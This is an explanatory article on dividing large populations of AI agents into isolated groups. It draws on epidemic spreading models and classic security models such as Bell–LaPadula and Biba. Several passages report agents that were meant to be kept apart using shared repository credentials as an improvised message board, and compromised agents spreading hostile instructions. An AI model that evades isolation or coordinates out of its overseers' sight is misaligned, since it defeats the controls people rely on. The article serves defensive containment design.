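# How large populations of interacting AI agents should be partitioned and isolated

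## What it means to divide a population of AI agents

An AI agent is a large language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model plans a step, calls a tool such as a search engine or a code interpreter, observes the result, and repeats the process until it finishes the task. This loop separates an agent from a chatbot that answers one question and stops, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues explain in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a framework funded by the Australian government. When many agents run at once, their operator has to decide which of them may communicate, which tools and data each may reach, how many should do the same job, and how to keep a failure from spreading. Dividing the agents into bounded groups is one way to settle several of these decisions at once.

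The numbers are already large. In September 2026 about 10,000 agents working at the same time resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that had stood open for roughly 90 years, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). In the same month Anthropic announced that its Claude agents had searched a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new enzyme systems over 21.5 hours and 949 sessions, as Constantin reported in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (2026). (That is a count of sessions over the whole run, so fewer agents may have been active at any one moment.)

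Few of the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 had deliberately connected their agents, apart from using coding tools that launch helper agents to work in parallel. But assistants that serve different employees already work in the same documents, calendars and codebases, so a company can end up with a population of interacting agents without planning to.

### How one agent affects another

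A population is all the agents whose actions can affect one another, whoever owns them. A link is any route by which one agent can affect another. The obvious link is a message, and another is delegation, where an agent hands part of its task to an existing agent or to a new one it starts. The agent that receives the work tends to treat the request as authorised without checking where it came from.

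Agents can also be linked without sending each other messages. One agent can write to a shared file or memory that another later reads and acts on. Shared tools and credentials also create links, since two agents that log in to the same service with the same key can leave information there for each other. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used shared credentials for a software package repository to leave each other messages. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) cites this incident as a reason for its work on containment.

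Two agents built on the same model may have no link between them, yet a flaw in the model is present in both. Reid and colleagues point out that when an operator starts many agents from one specification, the flaw repeats identically across all of them, which has no real parallel in a workforce of people who think independently. The model is a shared dependency, meaning a service, credential, store or model that several groups rely on. Some shared dependencies are also links, as the repository credentials were, because agents could use them to write as well as read.

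### Groups, gateways and a company with 1,000 agents

A group is a set of agents that may interact freely with one another but only under restrictions with the rest of the population. Partitioning means deciding which agents, data and tools belong to which group, and isolation means enforcing that decision. When two groups need to exchange something, the operator can send it through a gateway, a controlled point that all traffic between them must pass through. The gateway might be a program that rejects any message not in a fixed format, a separate model that reads each message, or a person.

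Suppose an insurance company runs 1,000 agents in 20 groups of 50. One group sorts incoming claims, another looks for fraud, another answers customers, and several write software. Agents within a group message one another and share a file store, and anything sent to another group goes through a gateway. All 20 groups rely on one login service, one package repository and one model from one supplier. The company owns every agent, so this example leaves out the harder cases, where several organisations share a set of rules or no common authority exists.

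Without the division, 1,000 agents form 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs, and an error could pass directly between any two agents. Dividing them into 20 groups of 50 leaves 20 × (50 × 49 / 2) = 24,500 pairs, about 5% of the total. Engineers call the amount of damage one failure can do, to the population or its surroundings, its blast radius. If the gateways hold, an error that starts among the claims agents can spread to at most 50 agents, but the blast radius also includes the damage those agents do to the outside world, such as paying false claims, which can easily be the larger part.

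Dividing the 1,000 agents into 100 groups of ten would cut the number of direct pairs further, to 4,500. But the number of pairs of groups would rise from 190, with 20 groups, to 4,950. More of the company's ordinary work would have to cross a gateway, and somebody would have to write the rules for each crossing. Smaller groups also wouldn't remove the agents' shared dependencies, so a flaw in the model they share would still be present in all of them from the first day.

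### Four design tools

Partitioning limits how far problems can spread along links. It does little to protect agents inside the group where a problem starts, which remain as exposed to one another as before, and it cannot stop harmful material that a gateway lets through.

Access control is the set of rules that say which agent may read, change or use which resource. The usual aim is least privilege, meaning that each agent gets only the access its task requires. Delegation makes this awkward, because an agent that can start other agents might hand them powers it lacks itself. The system that Zhan and colleagues built closes that gap with a rule of inheritance. If a parent agent p starts a child agent c, then

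Scope(c) ⊆ Grant(c) ∩ Scope(p)

where Grant(c) is what the administrator allows that agent to do in general, and Scope(p) is what the parent may do in its present task. The child gets at most the overlap. In the insurance company, a claims agent with permission only to read files could not start a helper that makes payments, even if such helpers normally can.

Access control does not stop errors that agents make while staying within their permissions. For example, a claims agent might read a policy summary that contains an error and then pay the wrong amount, though it is authorized both to read the summary and to make the payment. Zhan and colleagues start from this problem, in which a faulty output spreads across tasks and machines although no agent exceeds its permissions.

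Replication gives several agents the same job, so that the company survives the failure of one. It works well when failures are independent, as when a single machine crashes, but less well when the replicas share a weakness. Reid and colleagues cite a test of more than 350 language models in which, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Agreement among three agents may therefore be much weaker evidence than agreement among three people. Replicas also cost money to run, and each one that holds a credential is another place it can leak from.

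Fault isolation keeps a failure that has already happened from causing others. It requires somebody to notice the failure and know where its effects have spread. Zhan and colleagues use a small smart-home service to show how much depends on when the failure is noticed. A planning agent supplies a schedule once, at the start. An assistant reads the schedule, answers users and operates a desk lamp. A separate automation agent runs two other devices and never reads the schedule. The researchers corrupted one entry in the schedule, then raised an alarm either before the assistant had read it or 15 seconds after the assistant began serving users.

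When the alarm came early, blocking the schedule was enough to prevent any faulty lamp commands, and all 45 of the assistant's answers were correct. Blocking the schedule did not help when the alarm came late. In the typical run, 7 faulty lamp commands had already gone out by then, and 13 more followed because the bad entry was already in the assistant's memory. Blocking every device command protected the lamp, but it also stopped the automation agent, which had made no errors.

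Airlock, the researchers' own system, records what each agent has read and stops only the work that the bad data has reached. After the late alarm, it blocked all 13 commands and left the automation running. Shutting down the assistant's whole team did equally well on both counts, and Airlock's default setting also left users without answers. A finer setting withdrew only the assistant's permission to operate the lamp, so users still got replies, but these were based on the bad schedule. After the early alarm, Airlock did worse than the crude method, with about 9 correct answers against 45. Tracing is therefore useful mainly when the fault has spread and there is unaffected work nearby worth saving. None of the methods compared could recall the 7 commands that had already reached the lamp.

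### Partitions on paper and partitions in force

A company can divide its agents on paper, by drawing a chart or instructing each agent to contact only members of its own group. This partition holds as long as every agent follows the instruction, but an instruction is only text that the model reads alongside other text, some of which may come from an attacker. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research on such failures and sorts them by the boundary that failed first: between user and agent, agent and tool, decision and action, one agent and another, or the whole system and its environment. It concludes that safety improves when designers build these boundaries into the system's structure instead of leaving them to prompts.

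An enforced partition is one that an agent cannot cross, whatever it outputs. *Quine* (2026) describes a design in which each agent runs as an ordinary operating-system process. The hardware keeps each agent's memory separate, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, limits the resources each process can use and the networks it can reach. The kernel ends any process that exceeds its limits, whether the agent is hostile or buggy. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends nesting several such barriers, from the inside out: a sandbox around the process, restrictions on file and network access, and limits on request rate and spending.

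Even so, an operating system cannot judge the content of what passes over a connection it permits, so a wrong figure in a properly addressed message gets through. Enforcement also covers only the routes that somebody thought to control. Zhan and colleagues keep credentials away from the agents and make every message and action go through a local control program, but their guarantees cover only the actions registered with that program and assume that the program itself is sound. The insurance company can test a boundary in practice by having an agent in the claims group try to reach the fraud group's files by every means it has, including the login service and the package repository that both groups use.

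### Why not cut every link

By this reasoning, a population of 1,000 agents would be safest if the agents never affected one another, but the company would then lose most of the reason for running them together.

Links between groups of agents can be used to spread good ideas, as they were in OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes. The company divided its agents into groups that could communicate internally, and gave different groups different versions of the problem, so that those aiming at a proof worked apart from those aiming at a disproof. Nearly 100 agents working together for about 50 hours settled a related question about the Euler equations. OpenAI then put that result into the prompts of the agents working on Navier–Stokes, and later used Codex, its coding agent, to gather the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the solution had received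 such guidance. In effect this was a partition with a gateway, and the partition was meant at least partly to keep approaches diverse. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages on the problem. It is hard to say how much the exchange contributed, because OpenAI describes no comparable run without it.

Links between agents also let them check one another's work. In Anthropic's enzyme search, one agent carried out each task and a second reviewed it, and the agents filed 19 reports for people to examine. It is less clear whether such checking works in general. Reid and colleagues cite a study of a planner, an executor and a critic working in a chain. In that study, a flawed plan was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received.

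A compromised agent can use the same routes to spread hostile instructions, for example by including an attacker's text in an ordinary message to other agents. Jing and colleagues review several experiments in which harmful content spread through discussion and shared memory. Agents can also use these routes to coordinate when nobody asked them to, as happened on OpenAI's improvised message board.

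Useful and harmful traffic often take the same routes. Suppose an agent in the insurer's claims group notices that forged repair invoices share an unusual numbering pattern. The other 19 groups would benefit from hearing about it. But if honest garages use the same numbering, the same message would lead the whole company to refuse honest claims. To reliably block only mistaken warnings, a gateway would first have to establish whether the pattern indicates forgery. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* frames the designer's task as finding the tightest containment that still lets the agent do its job. That seems right, but it leaves open how to find that level of containment for 1,000 agents whose jobs depend on one another.

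### The kinds of evidence

Different kinds of evidence on how to partition AI agents can establish different things. Mathematical models show what follows from stated assumptions, for instance how the size of an outbreak depends on the number of links between groups, but they cannot show that real agents meet those assumptions. Security theory can give a stronger result, a proof that an agent cannot reach a resource no matter how it behaves, but the proof covers only the routes included in the model of the system.

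Ecosystems, cloud services and banks have internal boundaries and long records of actual failures. Their parts are not language models, so each lesson needs an argument for why it should apply to AI agents. Experiments with language-model agents don't need that argument, and they can compare the same population with and without a barrier. However, they often use only a few agents, as in the smart-home service, and models that newer ones soon replace.

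The incidents of 2026 involved behaviour that nobody had planned, even when it arose during planned work. OpenAI's agents, for example, built their message board during the company's internal cybersecurity evaluations. One incident is enough to prove that a failure can happen, but it doesn't show how often boundaries fail, because nobody counts the days on which a boundary held. The fullest account also often comes from the company responsible. The rules of institutions and states show who has the power to impose a boundary and what they currently require, but not whether the boundary works.

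## Mathematical models of how trouble spreads between groups

Several papers from 2026 use equations that epidemiologists developed decades earlier to describe how infections move through divided populations. Instead of an infection, AI agents might spread a false claim, a hostile instruction or a forbidden shortcut. An agent counts as affected once it acts on the bad material and can pass it on. With a few measurements, the insurance company could use these models to estimate how much can leak through its gateways before a local fault spreads company-wide.

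### The reproduction number

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of further agents that one affected agent affects while nearly all the others are still unaffected. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, write it for identical agents as

R = d × q

where d is the number of agents that receive material from an affected agent before something corrects or stops it, and q is the probability that a recipient adopts the material. Suppose a claims agent passes a forged rule to ten colleagues and each adopts it with a probability of 5%. Then R is 0.5. The first agent affects half an agent on average, the next round adds a quarter, and the average total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 agents. If the probability is 20%, R is 2, and each round is on average twice the size of the last until unaffected agents run short. The sum equals 1/(1 − R) when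 R is below one and grows without limit otherwise, which is why spread has a threshold at one.

Above the threshold a large outbreak is possible but not certain, because the first agent may happen to affect nobody. If the number of agents each one affects follows a Poisson distribution, the pattern that many small independent chances produce, then the probability z of a large outbreak solves

z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

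and the same z is the share of the population that a large outbreak reaches. For R = 2, z is about 0.8.

Wu and colleagues treat the first failure separately from its spread. If each decision independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting trouble, the chance that at least one of 10,000 decisions starts it is about 63%. A population of 1,000 agents makes that many decisions after ten each. Making first failures rarer therefore mostly delays trouble if R stays above one. Correcting affected agents sooner lowers R, because each one reaches fewer others.

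### From group to group

A single reproduction number ignores the division into groups. Ball, Mollison and Scalia-Tomba (1997), in *Epidemics with Two Levels of Mixing*, gave each individual two kinds of contact, frequent ones inside its own group and rarer ones with the population at large. Their threshold depends on the product

R* = μ × R_G

Here μ is the average size of the outbreak that one affected individual starts inside its group, counting itself, and R_G is the average number of individuals that each affected one affects through the wider contacts. Trouble can spread widely from group to group only if R* exceeds one. R_G is multiplied by μ because every individual the local outbreak reaches could carry it out of the group.

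If R inside one of the insurer's groups of 50 is 2, with Poisson contacts, one affected agent starts a large local outbreak with probability about 0.8, and that outbreak reaches about 40 agents. Otherwise the trouble usually dies out after an agent or two. The mean outbreak is therefore about 0.8 × 40 = 32 agents. R* stays below one only if each affected agent affects, on average, fewer than 1/32 of an agent outside its group.

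This standard is hard for a gateway to meet. Suppose each affected agent sends two bad items to other groups before anyone stops it, and recipients adopt one in four. Without filtering, R_G is 0.5 and R* is 16, so the gateway would have to stop about 94% of the bad items.

Being under the threshold doesn't make the other groups safe. At R* = 0.5 the average outbreak still touches two groups and about 64 agents. At R* = 2, a company-wide outbreak would reach roughly 640 of the 1,000 agents. (Ball and colleagues prove their threshold for a very large number of groups, so with only 20 these figures are rough.)

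### Would smaller groups help?

With groups of ten and the same internal R of 2, multiplying 0.8 by 8 gives a mean outbreak of 6.4 agents. Adding the small outbreaks that die out raises this to 6.9, and an exact calculation gives about 6.8. The approximation is rough at this size because large and small outbreaks are hard to distinguish in a group of ten. The limit on outside transmissions rises to about 1/7 per affected agent, and the gateway in the example would need to stop only about 70% of the bad items.

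The limit is a little under five times looser than before, so the company would end up slightly worse off if the extra gateway traffic between smaller groups let five times as many bad items through.

Much also depends on why R was 2. If each agent consults a fixed number of colleagues, R may well stay at 2 in a smaller group. If each agent broadcasts to everyone in its group, reducing the group to ten agents cuts its listeners from 49 to 9, and R falls to about 0.37. The mean local outbreak is then about 1.5 agents, and containment is possible with up to two outside transmissions for every three affected agents.

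Ball and colleagues show that the largest difference comes from whether R inside the group is above or below one. When it is below one, the mean outbreak stays under 1/(1 − R) however large the group is, but when it is above one, the mean outbreak grows in proportion to the group's size. In their example, groups have 1,000 members, the internal R is 3 and R_G is 1. Each individual directly infects about four others, yet R* is about 900. Vaccinating everyone in 80% of the groups leaves R* at 180. Vaccinating 80% of the members of every group instead lowers the internal R to 0.6 and R* to 0.5, which ends the epidemic.

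For agents, the counterpart of vaccination would be resistance, such as checking every claim against the policy database before acting on it. In the model, spreading resistant agents through all the groups works better than making a few groups fully resistant. The margin for error is small, however, and in the same example the whole effort fails if just 1% of groups reach only 50% coverage. A company that can treat only whole groups, chosen at random, must treat a fraction 1 − 1/R* of them, according to *Reproduction numbers for epidemic models with households and other social structures II* (2014). That is half the groups when R* is 2, and 94% when it is 16.

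The spread also depends on the direction of traffic between groups. For populations of several types, Wu and colleagues replace R with a table of how many agents of each type one affected agent of any given type will affect. The table's largest eigenvalue, which is the long-run growth factor per step, then takes the place of R. Suppose each affected claims agent affects four software agents, each affected software agent affects half a claims agent on average, and neither kind affects its own. Every round trip doubles the number affected, so the growth factor is √2, or about 1.4, and the trouble spreads although neither group can sustain it alone. If the gateway let nothing back from the software agents, the growth factor would be zero, and trouble that started among the claims agents would still reach the software agents but would stop there.

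### Hubs

The models so far assume that all agents have similar chances to spread trouble. Real populations usually have hubs, such as a coordinating agent that hands out work to hundreds of others. In a randomly wired population of 1,000 agents with 7 links each, an affected agent can pass trouble along 6 links, all but the one the trouble came by. Trouble can then spread widely once the probability of transmission per link exceeds 1/6. In a second randomly wired population of the same size, 990 agents have 5 links each and ten coordinators have 200 each. The average is still about 7, but 29% of all link ends belong to coordinators. An agent reached along a random link therefore has about 60 other links on average, and the threshold falls to about 1/60.

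*Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, which drew on records of computer viruses, examines an extreme case. In a scale-free network, a few nodes have enormous numbers of links. The epidemic threshold approaches zero as such a network grows, so even a weak infection can persist. *Epidemic outbreaks in complex heterogeneous networks*, by Moreno, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, reached the same result for infections that leave lasting immunity.

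Immunity does matter in networks with milder hubs. *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks* (2010) finds that these networks have an epidemic threshold if recovered nodes stay immune, and conjectures that they have none if the infection can settle into a steady state. Agents probably resemble the second, worse case, because in the model of Wu and colleagues an agent can be affected again after its session is reset.

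Other results suggest ways to limit spread through hubs. *Epidemic threshold in structured scale-free networks* finds that tight local clustering can restore a threshold, and suggests that this happens because the hubs in such networks are not directly connected to one another. In *Epidemic spreading on heterogeneous networks with identical infectivity*, Yang, Wang and colleagues let every node make only A contacts per time step, however many links it has. The threshold was then 1/A regardless of the network's shape. Limiting how many agents a coordinator may contact per hour would imitate that rule, but it would also slow the coordinator's legitimate work.

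### When adoption needs several sources

All of these models assume that one contact can be enough to spread trouble. *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) calls this simple contagion. In complex contagion, by contrast, a person adopts a behaviour only after seeing it in at least two different people, and repeated exposure to the same person doesn't count. The idea was meant for risky or unproven behaviours, such as joining a protest or buying a new technology.

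A single link between two distant groups is enough to spread a simple contagion, but a complex contagion needs a wide bridge, meaning several links that end close together. When adoption takes two sources, the bridge in Centola and Macy's basic ring-shaped network needs three links. Two of them convert one member of the new neighbourhood, and the third link and that member together convert another. When adoption takes *a* sources, the bridge needs *a*(*a* + 1)/2 links.

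Tight groups supply this reinforcement, because members who share contacts hear the same thing from several of them. In simulations with 40,000 nodes of eight neighbours each, Centola and Macy replaced local links with random ones. A few random links could speed up a contagion that needed two sources, but once about 10% of the links were random it hardly ever spread. For a contagion that needed three sources, the limit was about 3% random links. Partitioning agents into dense groups can therefore help a behaviour take hold inside a group while making it harder for the behaviour to spread to other groups.

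How well this applies to language models is less clear. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) concludes that long links speed up complex contagion as well when people's choices are somewhat noisy, as they are in practice. Early evidence from language-model agents is mixed. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026), Banerjee and Moghaddas saw a claim spread further in clustered networks than in random ones, while one small simulation in *Bias Cascade* (2026) showed the opposite.

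Agents also differ from people in a way that could matter for gateways. Banerjee and Moghaddas told each agent in a single prompt how many of its peers had accepted a claim, and the agents responded to that number. If so, one message reporting that seven claims agents agree might have the same effect as seven links, and a narrow gateway would offer less protection than the theory suggests. A gateway could remove such counts, though other groups sometimes have good reason to use them.

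Hubs can be less effective at spreading a contagion that needs reinforcement. A hub's many contacts who have not adopted can keep it from adopting, and a hub that has adopted cannot by itself convert a neighbour that needs two sources. In Centola and Macy's hub-heavy network, a contagion that needed two sources almost stopped spreading once 0.1% of links were random.

*Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies* (Lu, Meng et al., 2026) makes a similar argument about Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents where a few hubs dominate the discussions. Its model implies that a norm would need over 30% initial support to spread across the platform. In the paper's simulations, rule-following agents copied a norm either from one other agent or from the majority of a small group. When 5% held the norm at the start, it reached about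 91% of the population through pairs and under 2% through groups of three. When 15% held it, it reached 97% through groups of three. These results are good evidence that group reinforcement produces a sudden tipping point, but weaker evidence about hubs, because the simulations varied group size, not the dominance of hubs.

Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, come to nearly the opposite view of hubs. They measured f(m, k), the probability that an agent shares a post when m of its k contacts have shared it. An agent gets a fresh chance each time another contact shares, so the probability that it has shared by the time m contacts have done so is

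1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k))

Equations extending this to the whole network predicted fairly well how far posts spread among 1,000 simulated agents. Agents with many contacts shared a post after a smaller fraction of those contacts had shared it, and widespread sharing generally started more easily in hub-heavy networks than in random networks with a similar number of links. Whether a hub slows or spreads a behaviour therefore depends on how agents respond to their contacts, which a chart of the links doesn't show.

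### Can a network be reliable and still contain errors?

Cutting links inside a group lowers R, but it also leaves each agent with fewer others that might catch its mistakes. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) ask when a network can have enough links for checking but not so many that errors multiply.

The model describes how one false claim spreads. A susceptible agent has not received the claim. An exposed agent has received it but not repeated it, an infectious agent asserts it or passes it on as true, and a corrected agent rejects it and still has the evidence against it. Exposed agents can go straight to corrected. A corrected agent that loses its evidence becomes susceptible again, which could easily happen when its working memory fills up.

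If all agents are alike and each has k links, the reproduction number of the error is

R_err = q × τ × k

where q is the probability that an exposed agent adopts the claim (lower if some agents have already checked it) and τ measures how much exposure an infectious agent causes along each link before something corrects it. An error introduced into the network dies out if R_err is below one.

For the benefit of links, Niu and colleagues use a simple vote. Each agent combines its own answer with those of its k neighbours and takes the majority. All the answers are independent and equally likely to be right. Let k* be the smallest number of neighbours that reaches the accuracy the designer wants. A network in which every agent has k links can then meet both demands if

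k* ≤ k < 1/(qτ)

In Niu and colleagues' illustration, 32 agents are each right 65% of the time, and each needs 16 neighbours to reach the 90% target. With τ at 0.12 and q at one third, anything from 16 to 24 links per agent works. If q rises to two thirds, the upper limit drops to 12.5 and no network satisfies both conditions. They also prove that if a network exists in which every agent has exactly k* links, it has the lowest R_err of all networks that meet the accuracy target, which is another argument against hubs.

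Their figures can be combined with the two-level model. With q at one third and 16 links per agent, R_err is 0.64 and the mean local outbreak is at most about 2.8 agents. The limit on outside transmissions is then about one for every three affected agents, compared with one for every 32 in the insurer's groups of 50. Better checking inside a group could therefore make the limit much easier to meet at the gateway.

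The upper limit on links assumes that every extra link adds exposure. If each agent instead divides a fixed number b of messages among its neighbours, R_err equals q × b and doesn't depend on the number of links. This closely matches what Yang and colleagues found for limited contacts. But limiting messages also reduces the useful ones, which the voting calculation doesn't account for.

Niu and colleagues tested the theory in 21,000 simulations with 32 simple agents, counting an outbreak when the claim took hold in at least seven of them. With q at one third and a fixed exposure per link, the share of runs with outbreaks rose from 4.6% with 16 links to 19.6% with 30. R_err was only 0.64 at 16 links, so in a small population some outbreaks occur even below the threshold, and the risk rises gradually. Under the fixed budget, the outbreak rate still varied with the number of links, between 16%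 and 28% when q was two thirds.

They also gave 36 invented true-or-false tasks to six copies of the model grok-4.3 and planted a false answer in one copy. The false answer spread to an average of 0.67 neighbours when each agent had two links, 1.33 with four and 1.67 with five. A third of the exposed neighbours adopted it in every arrangement, but this rate came from the design. The researchers told each agent how reliable its own source and its neighbour's report were, and two of the six sources were less reliable than the neighbour's report. The agents followed the stated reliabilities in all 420 decisions. The test confirms that more links expose more agents, but it doesn't measure how readily agents adopt errors when they aren't told how reliable the sources are.

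The theory's weakest assumption is probably that votes are independent. Language models often share mistakes, so a majority of 17 may be much less accurate than the formula implies. The required number of neighbours would then rise, and perhaps no number would satisfy both conditions. The models described here also don't cover flaws that all the agents already share, since these don't have to spread from one agent to another.

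### What the models take for granted

The insurer would need numbers for adoption, exposure and correction to use any of these formulas. Wu and colleagues set out the equations but did not test spread from agent to agent. They warn that R cannot be read directly from a test of how one agent responds to one bad input. Baumann and Starnini show that such measurements can predict a cascade in a simple setting, where agents had no memory and chose only whether to share a post. The insurer's AI agents read long documents, rewrite what they pass on and remember some of it, so their adoption probability may well change as the information spreads.

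The most important assumption is that the designer knows the links and that the links don't change. Wu and colleagues distinguish the routes agents could use from those they actually use, and include only the latter in the calculation. None of the 2026 models lets an agent search for a new route, though OpenAI's agents did this when they turned a package repository into a message board.

*Absence of epidemic thresholds in a growing adaptive network* (2012) studies a network that keeps growing and rearranging its links, where new nodes tend to link to well-connected ones. Large hubs form while infection is rare, and these hubs remove the threshold that had kept it rare. Something similar could happen in a population of agents that comes to rely on a few popular services, although nobody has shown that it does.

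For the insurer's groups of 50, the allowance was one outside transmission for every 32 affected agents. Even with perfect gateways, R* would reach one if one in every 32 affected agents reached another group through the shared package repository and affected a single agent there.

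## Security theory on what each group may reach

The models of spread are used to calculate how far trouble can travel along a given set of links between agents. Security theory deals with which links can exist, so the insurer can apply it without knowing how readily a claims agent adopts a forged rule.

### Principles for shared computers

Much of the theory dates from the 1970s, when people who had no reason to trust one another shared large computers. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) collected eight design principles from that experience, four of which apply directly to AI agents.

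Least privilege limits the damage from an error and shortens the investigation. If only five of the insurer's 1,000 agents can issue payments, investigators of a false payment have only five histories to read. Separation of privilege requires two keys, held in different places, for an action, so that no single accident or deception is enough to cause it. The insurer might require both a claims agent and a fraud agent to approve every large payment. But if both agents read the same forged invoice, it may deceive them both.

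Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every resource. This requires a foolproof way to identify who is making each request. If 50 agents log in with one shared key, the service cannot tell which agent made a request. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of systems that remember the result of an earlier check. If a system checks an agent's permission at eleven and reuses the result, the agent could keep its access all afternoon even if the company withdrew permission at noon.

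Least common mechanism means that users should share as little machinery as possible, because anything they share is a potential path for information between them. The insurer's single package repository goes against this principle. Twenty separate repositories would remove the path, but the company would have to keep all of them up to date. Saltzer and Schroeder meant their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, so the shared repository needs careful review but not necessarily removal.

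### What delegation does to access

An access matrix is a table with a row for each agent, a column for each resource, and the agent's rights in the cell where they meet. A small part of the insurer's might look like this:

| | Claim files | Customer records | Payment system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims agent | read, write | read | none |
| Fraud agent | read | read | none |
| Payments agent | read | none | pay |

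The company can store the table by column, attaching to each resource a list of the agents that may use it, or by row, giving each agent a set of capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable token that gives any agent presenting it the access it names. Lists make it easy to see which agents can use the payment system and to remove one. Capabilities are easier to pass on, which suits agents that start helpers for a single job, but they are harder to revoke once copies exist.

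Suppose the payments agent wants a claims agent to settle claim 4417 and passes on its own ticket unchanged. The claims agent, which reads letters from strangers, can now pay anyone any amount. If it starts ten helpers and gives each a copy of the ticket, twelve agents will hold a power that the table gives only to the payments agent.

The payments agent could instead issue a narrower ticket, good for one payment of at most £900 on claim 4417. If every agent in a chain follows a rule like Airlock's and passes on only rights it holds, no helper in the chain can do more than the agent at its head. The third volume of *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell, 1974) describes a model in which a program can give others only the rights it holds itself. Bell then replaced this with a looser scheme, based on the Multics operating system, in which any program that can write to a directory can change who has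 access to the items directly inside it. Under that scheme, an agent with permission to edit a settings folder could give others rights it never had.

Narrowing each chain also doesn't limit what one agent can collect from several chains. A parent agent in the claims group might give a helper a ticket to read medical reports, and a parent in the customer group might give the same helper a ticket to send email. The helper would then hold both rights, although neither parent did.

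The current table therefore doesn't settle what an agent could eventually reach. In Saltzer and Schroeder's example, finding out whether a user called O'Hara could ever read a file requires checking whether O'Hara has access now, whether O'Hara can change the file's permissions, whether O'Hara can change who may change them, and so on. *Security Policies*, by Anderson, Stajano and Lee, describes a formal model by Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman for checking whether any sequence of commands can leak a right to a place where it was absent. Unlike simpler models, it covers the creation and deletion of files, but this also makes it harder to use for verification.

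### Rules for secrecy

Permission to read a file doesn't control what happens to the contents afterwards. A claims agent allowed to open a medical report could paste it into a file that all 1,000 agents can read. Bell and LaPadula (1973) began to treat such problems formally in the first volume of *Secure Computer Systems*, in response to the US Air Force's worries about shared mainframes.

In the Bell–LaPadula model, every agent and every item carries a label made up of a level, such as Public or Secret, and a set of categories, such as {medical}. Label *a* dominates label *b* if

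level(a) ≥ level(b) and categories(a) ⊇ categories(b)

An agent may read an item only if the agent's label dominates the item's, and may write to it only if the item's label dominates the agent's. An agent labelled (Secret, {medical}) can therefore read medical reports and the public help pages, but it cannot write to the help pages, even if instructions in a hostile letter lead it to try. The rule on writing was Bell and LaPadula's main innovation. It assumes that some programs are malicious or buggy, so it suits agents that strangers can manipulate.

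The result is a one-way link between groups, like the one that stopped trouble from circulating between the claims and software agents. Real one-way links tend to leak a little in the other direction. The US Naval Research Laboratory built a device, the Pump, that limits this leakage by buffering data and adding randomness.

It is hard to know in advance what level an agent will need. Under a variant called the high water mark, a program starts at the lowest level and rises to the level of the most sensitive data it has read. This seems to suit a language model, which may repeat anything in its context, but an agent that opens one medical report while answering a routine question then loses the right to send the answer. Anderson and colleagues report that files in such systems gradually move towards the highest level, and that many applications can't handle losing access to a file they were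 using.

Some trusted component has to make exceptions. Bell would exempt a program from the rule on writing only after someone had shown that it would not leak, and it's hard to see how to show that for a language model. Anderson and colleagues add that the exempt component often has to solve the hardest part of the problem, so the labels contribute little. They describe a ten-year, £500 million project to manage the Royal Air Force's stores, with separate databases for Restricted and Secret items and a pump between them. By the end, almost all the Secret information had stopped changing, and the RAF put it on a CD and locked it in a safe.

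The labels also need protection. McLean, a critic of the model, described an imaginary System Z in which an administrator lowers the label of any file on request. Every read then obeys the rules, but nothing stays secret. An agent that maintains the insurer's software could cause the same failure if it can edit the file that holds the labels.

### Rules for integrity, and both together

Bell–LaPadula lets anyone write to more secret files, so a stranger's letter can end up in the most secret one. Biba's model reverses the rules to protect trusted data from less trusted data. Its labels rank how much the company trusts each item, and an agent may neither read items that are less trusted than itself nor write to items that are more trusted. At the insurer, the agent that maintains the coverage rules couldn't read customers' letters, and the agents that read letters couldn't edit the rules,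 so a forged rule in a letter would have no permitted route into the rulebook.

LOMAC, an extension to Linux, applies a version of this policy in which a program drops to low trust as soon as it receives network traffic. An attacker who takes over the program then still can't alter the password file. An agent could similarly drop to low trust when it opens a web page. However, Anderson and colleagues point out that a virus on the low-trust side can still copy itself and spread over the network. Biba's rules would protect the rulebook but would not change the reproduction number among the letter-reading agents.

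Suppose the insurer uses one set of labels to protect both secrecy and integrity. An agent can then read an item only if the agent's label dominates the item's, for secrecy, and the item's label dominates the agent's, for integrity. The two labels must therefore be equal. The same is true of writing, so information can move "only sideways", as Anderson and colleagues put it. If each of the 20 groups had its own label, no group could communicate with another.

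Separate labels for secrecy and trust allow more information to move. It may move from A to B if B is at least as secret as A and no more trusted. With two levels of each, there are four kinds of item and 12 possible directions between different kinds. The rules permit five of these directions. All five lead towards items that are both secret and untrusted, and information in those items cannot move to any other kind.

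Claims work has this problem. Letters are untrusted and medical reports are secret, so an agent that has read both may write only to files that are secret and untrusted. But the agent has to produce payment instructions, which the payment system must trust, and replies to customers, which leave the company, and both break the rules. The insurer would need a gateway for each that can make exceptions, and would then rely on those gateways to make the right exceptions in its most common transactions.

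Anderson and colleagues mention that pairing high trust with low secrecy avoids the conflict for some kinds of data. System software has to be sound but needn't be secret, while a user's preferences may be the opposite. Both sets of rules then allow data to move in the same direction. This could work for the insurer's software groups, though it does little for a claims agent.

### When past reading decides future reading

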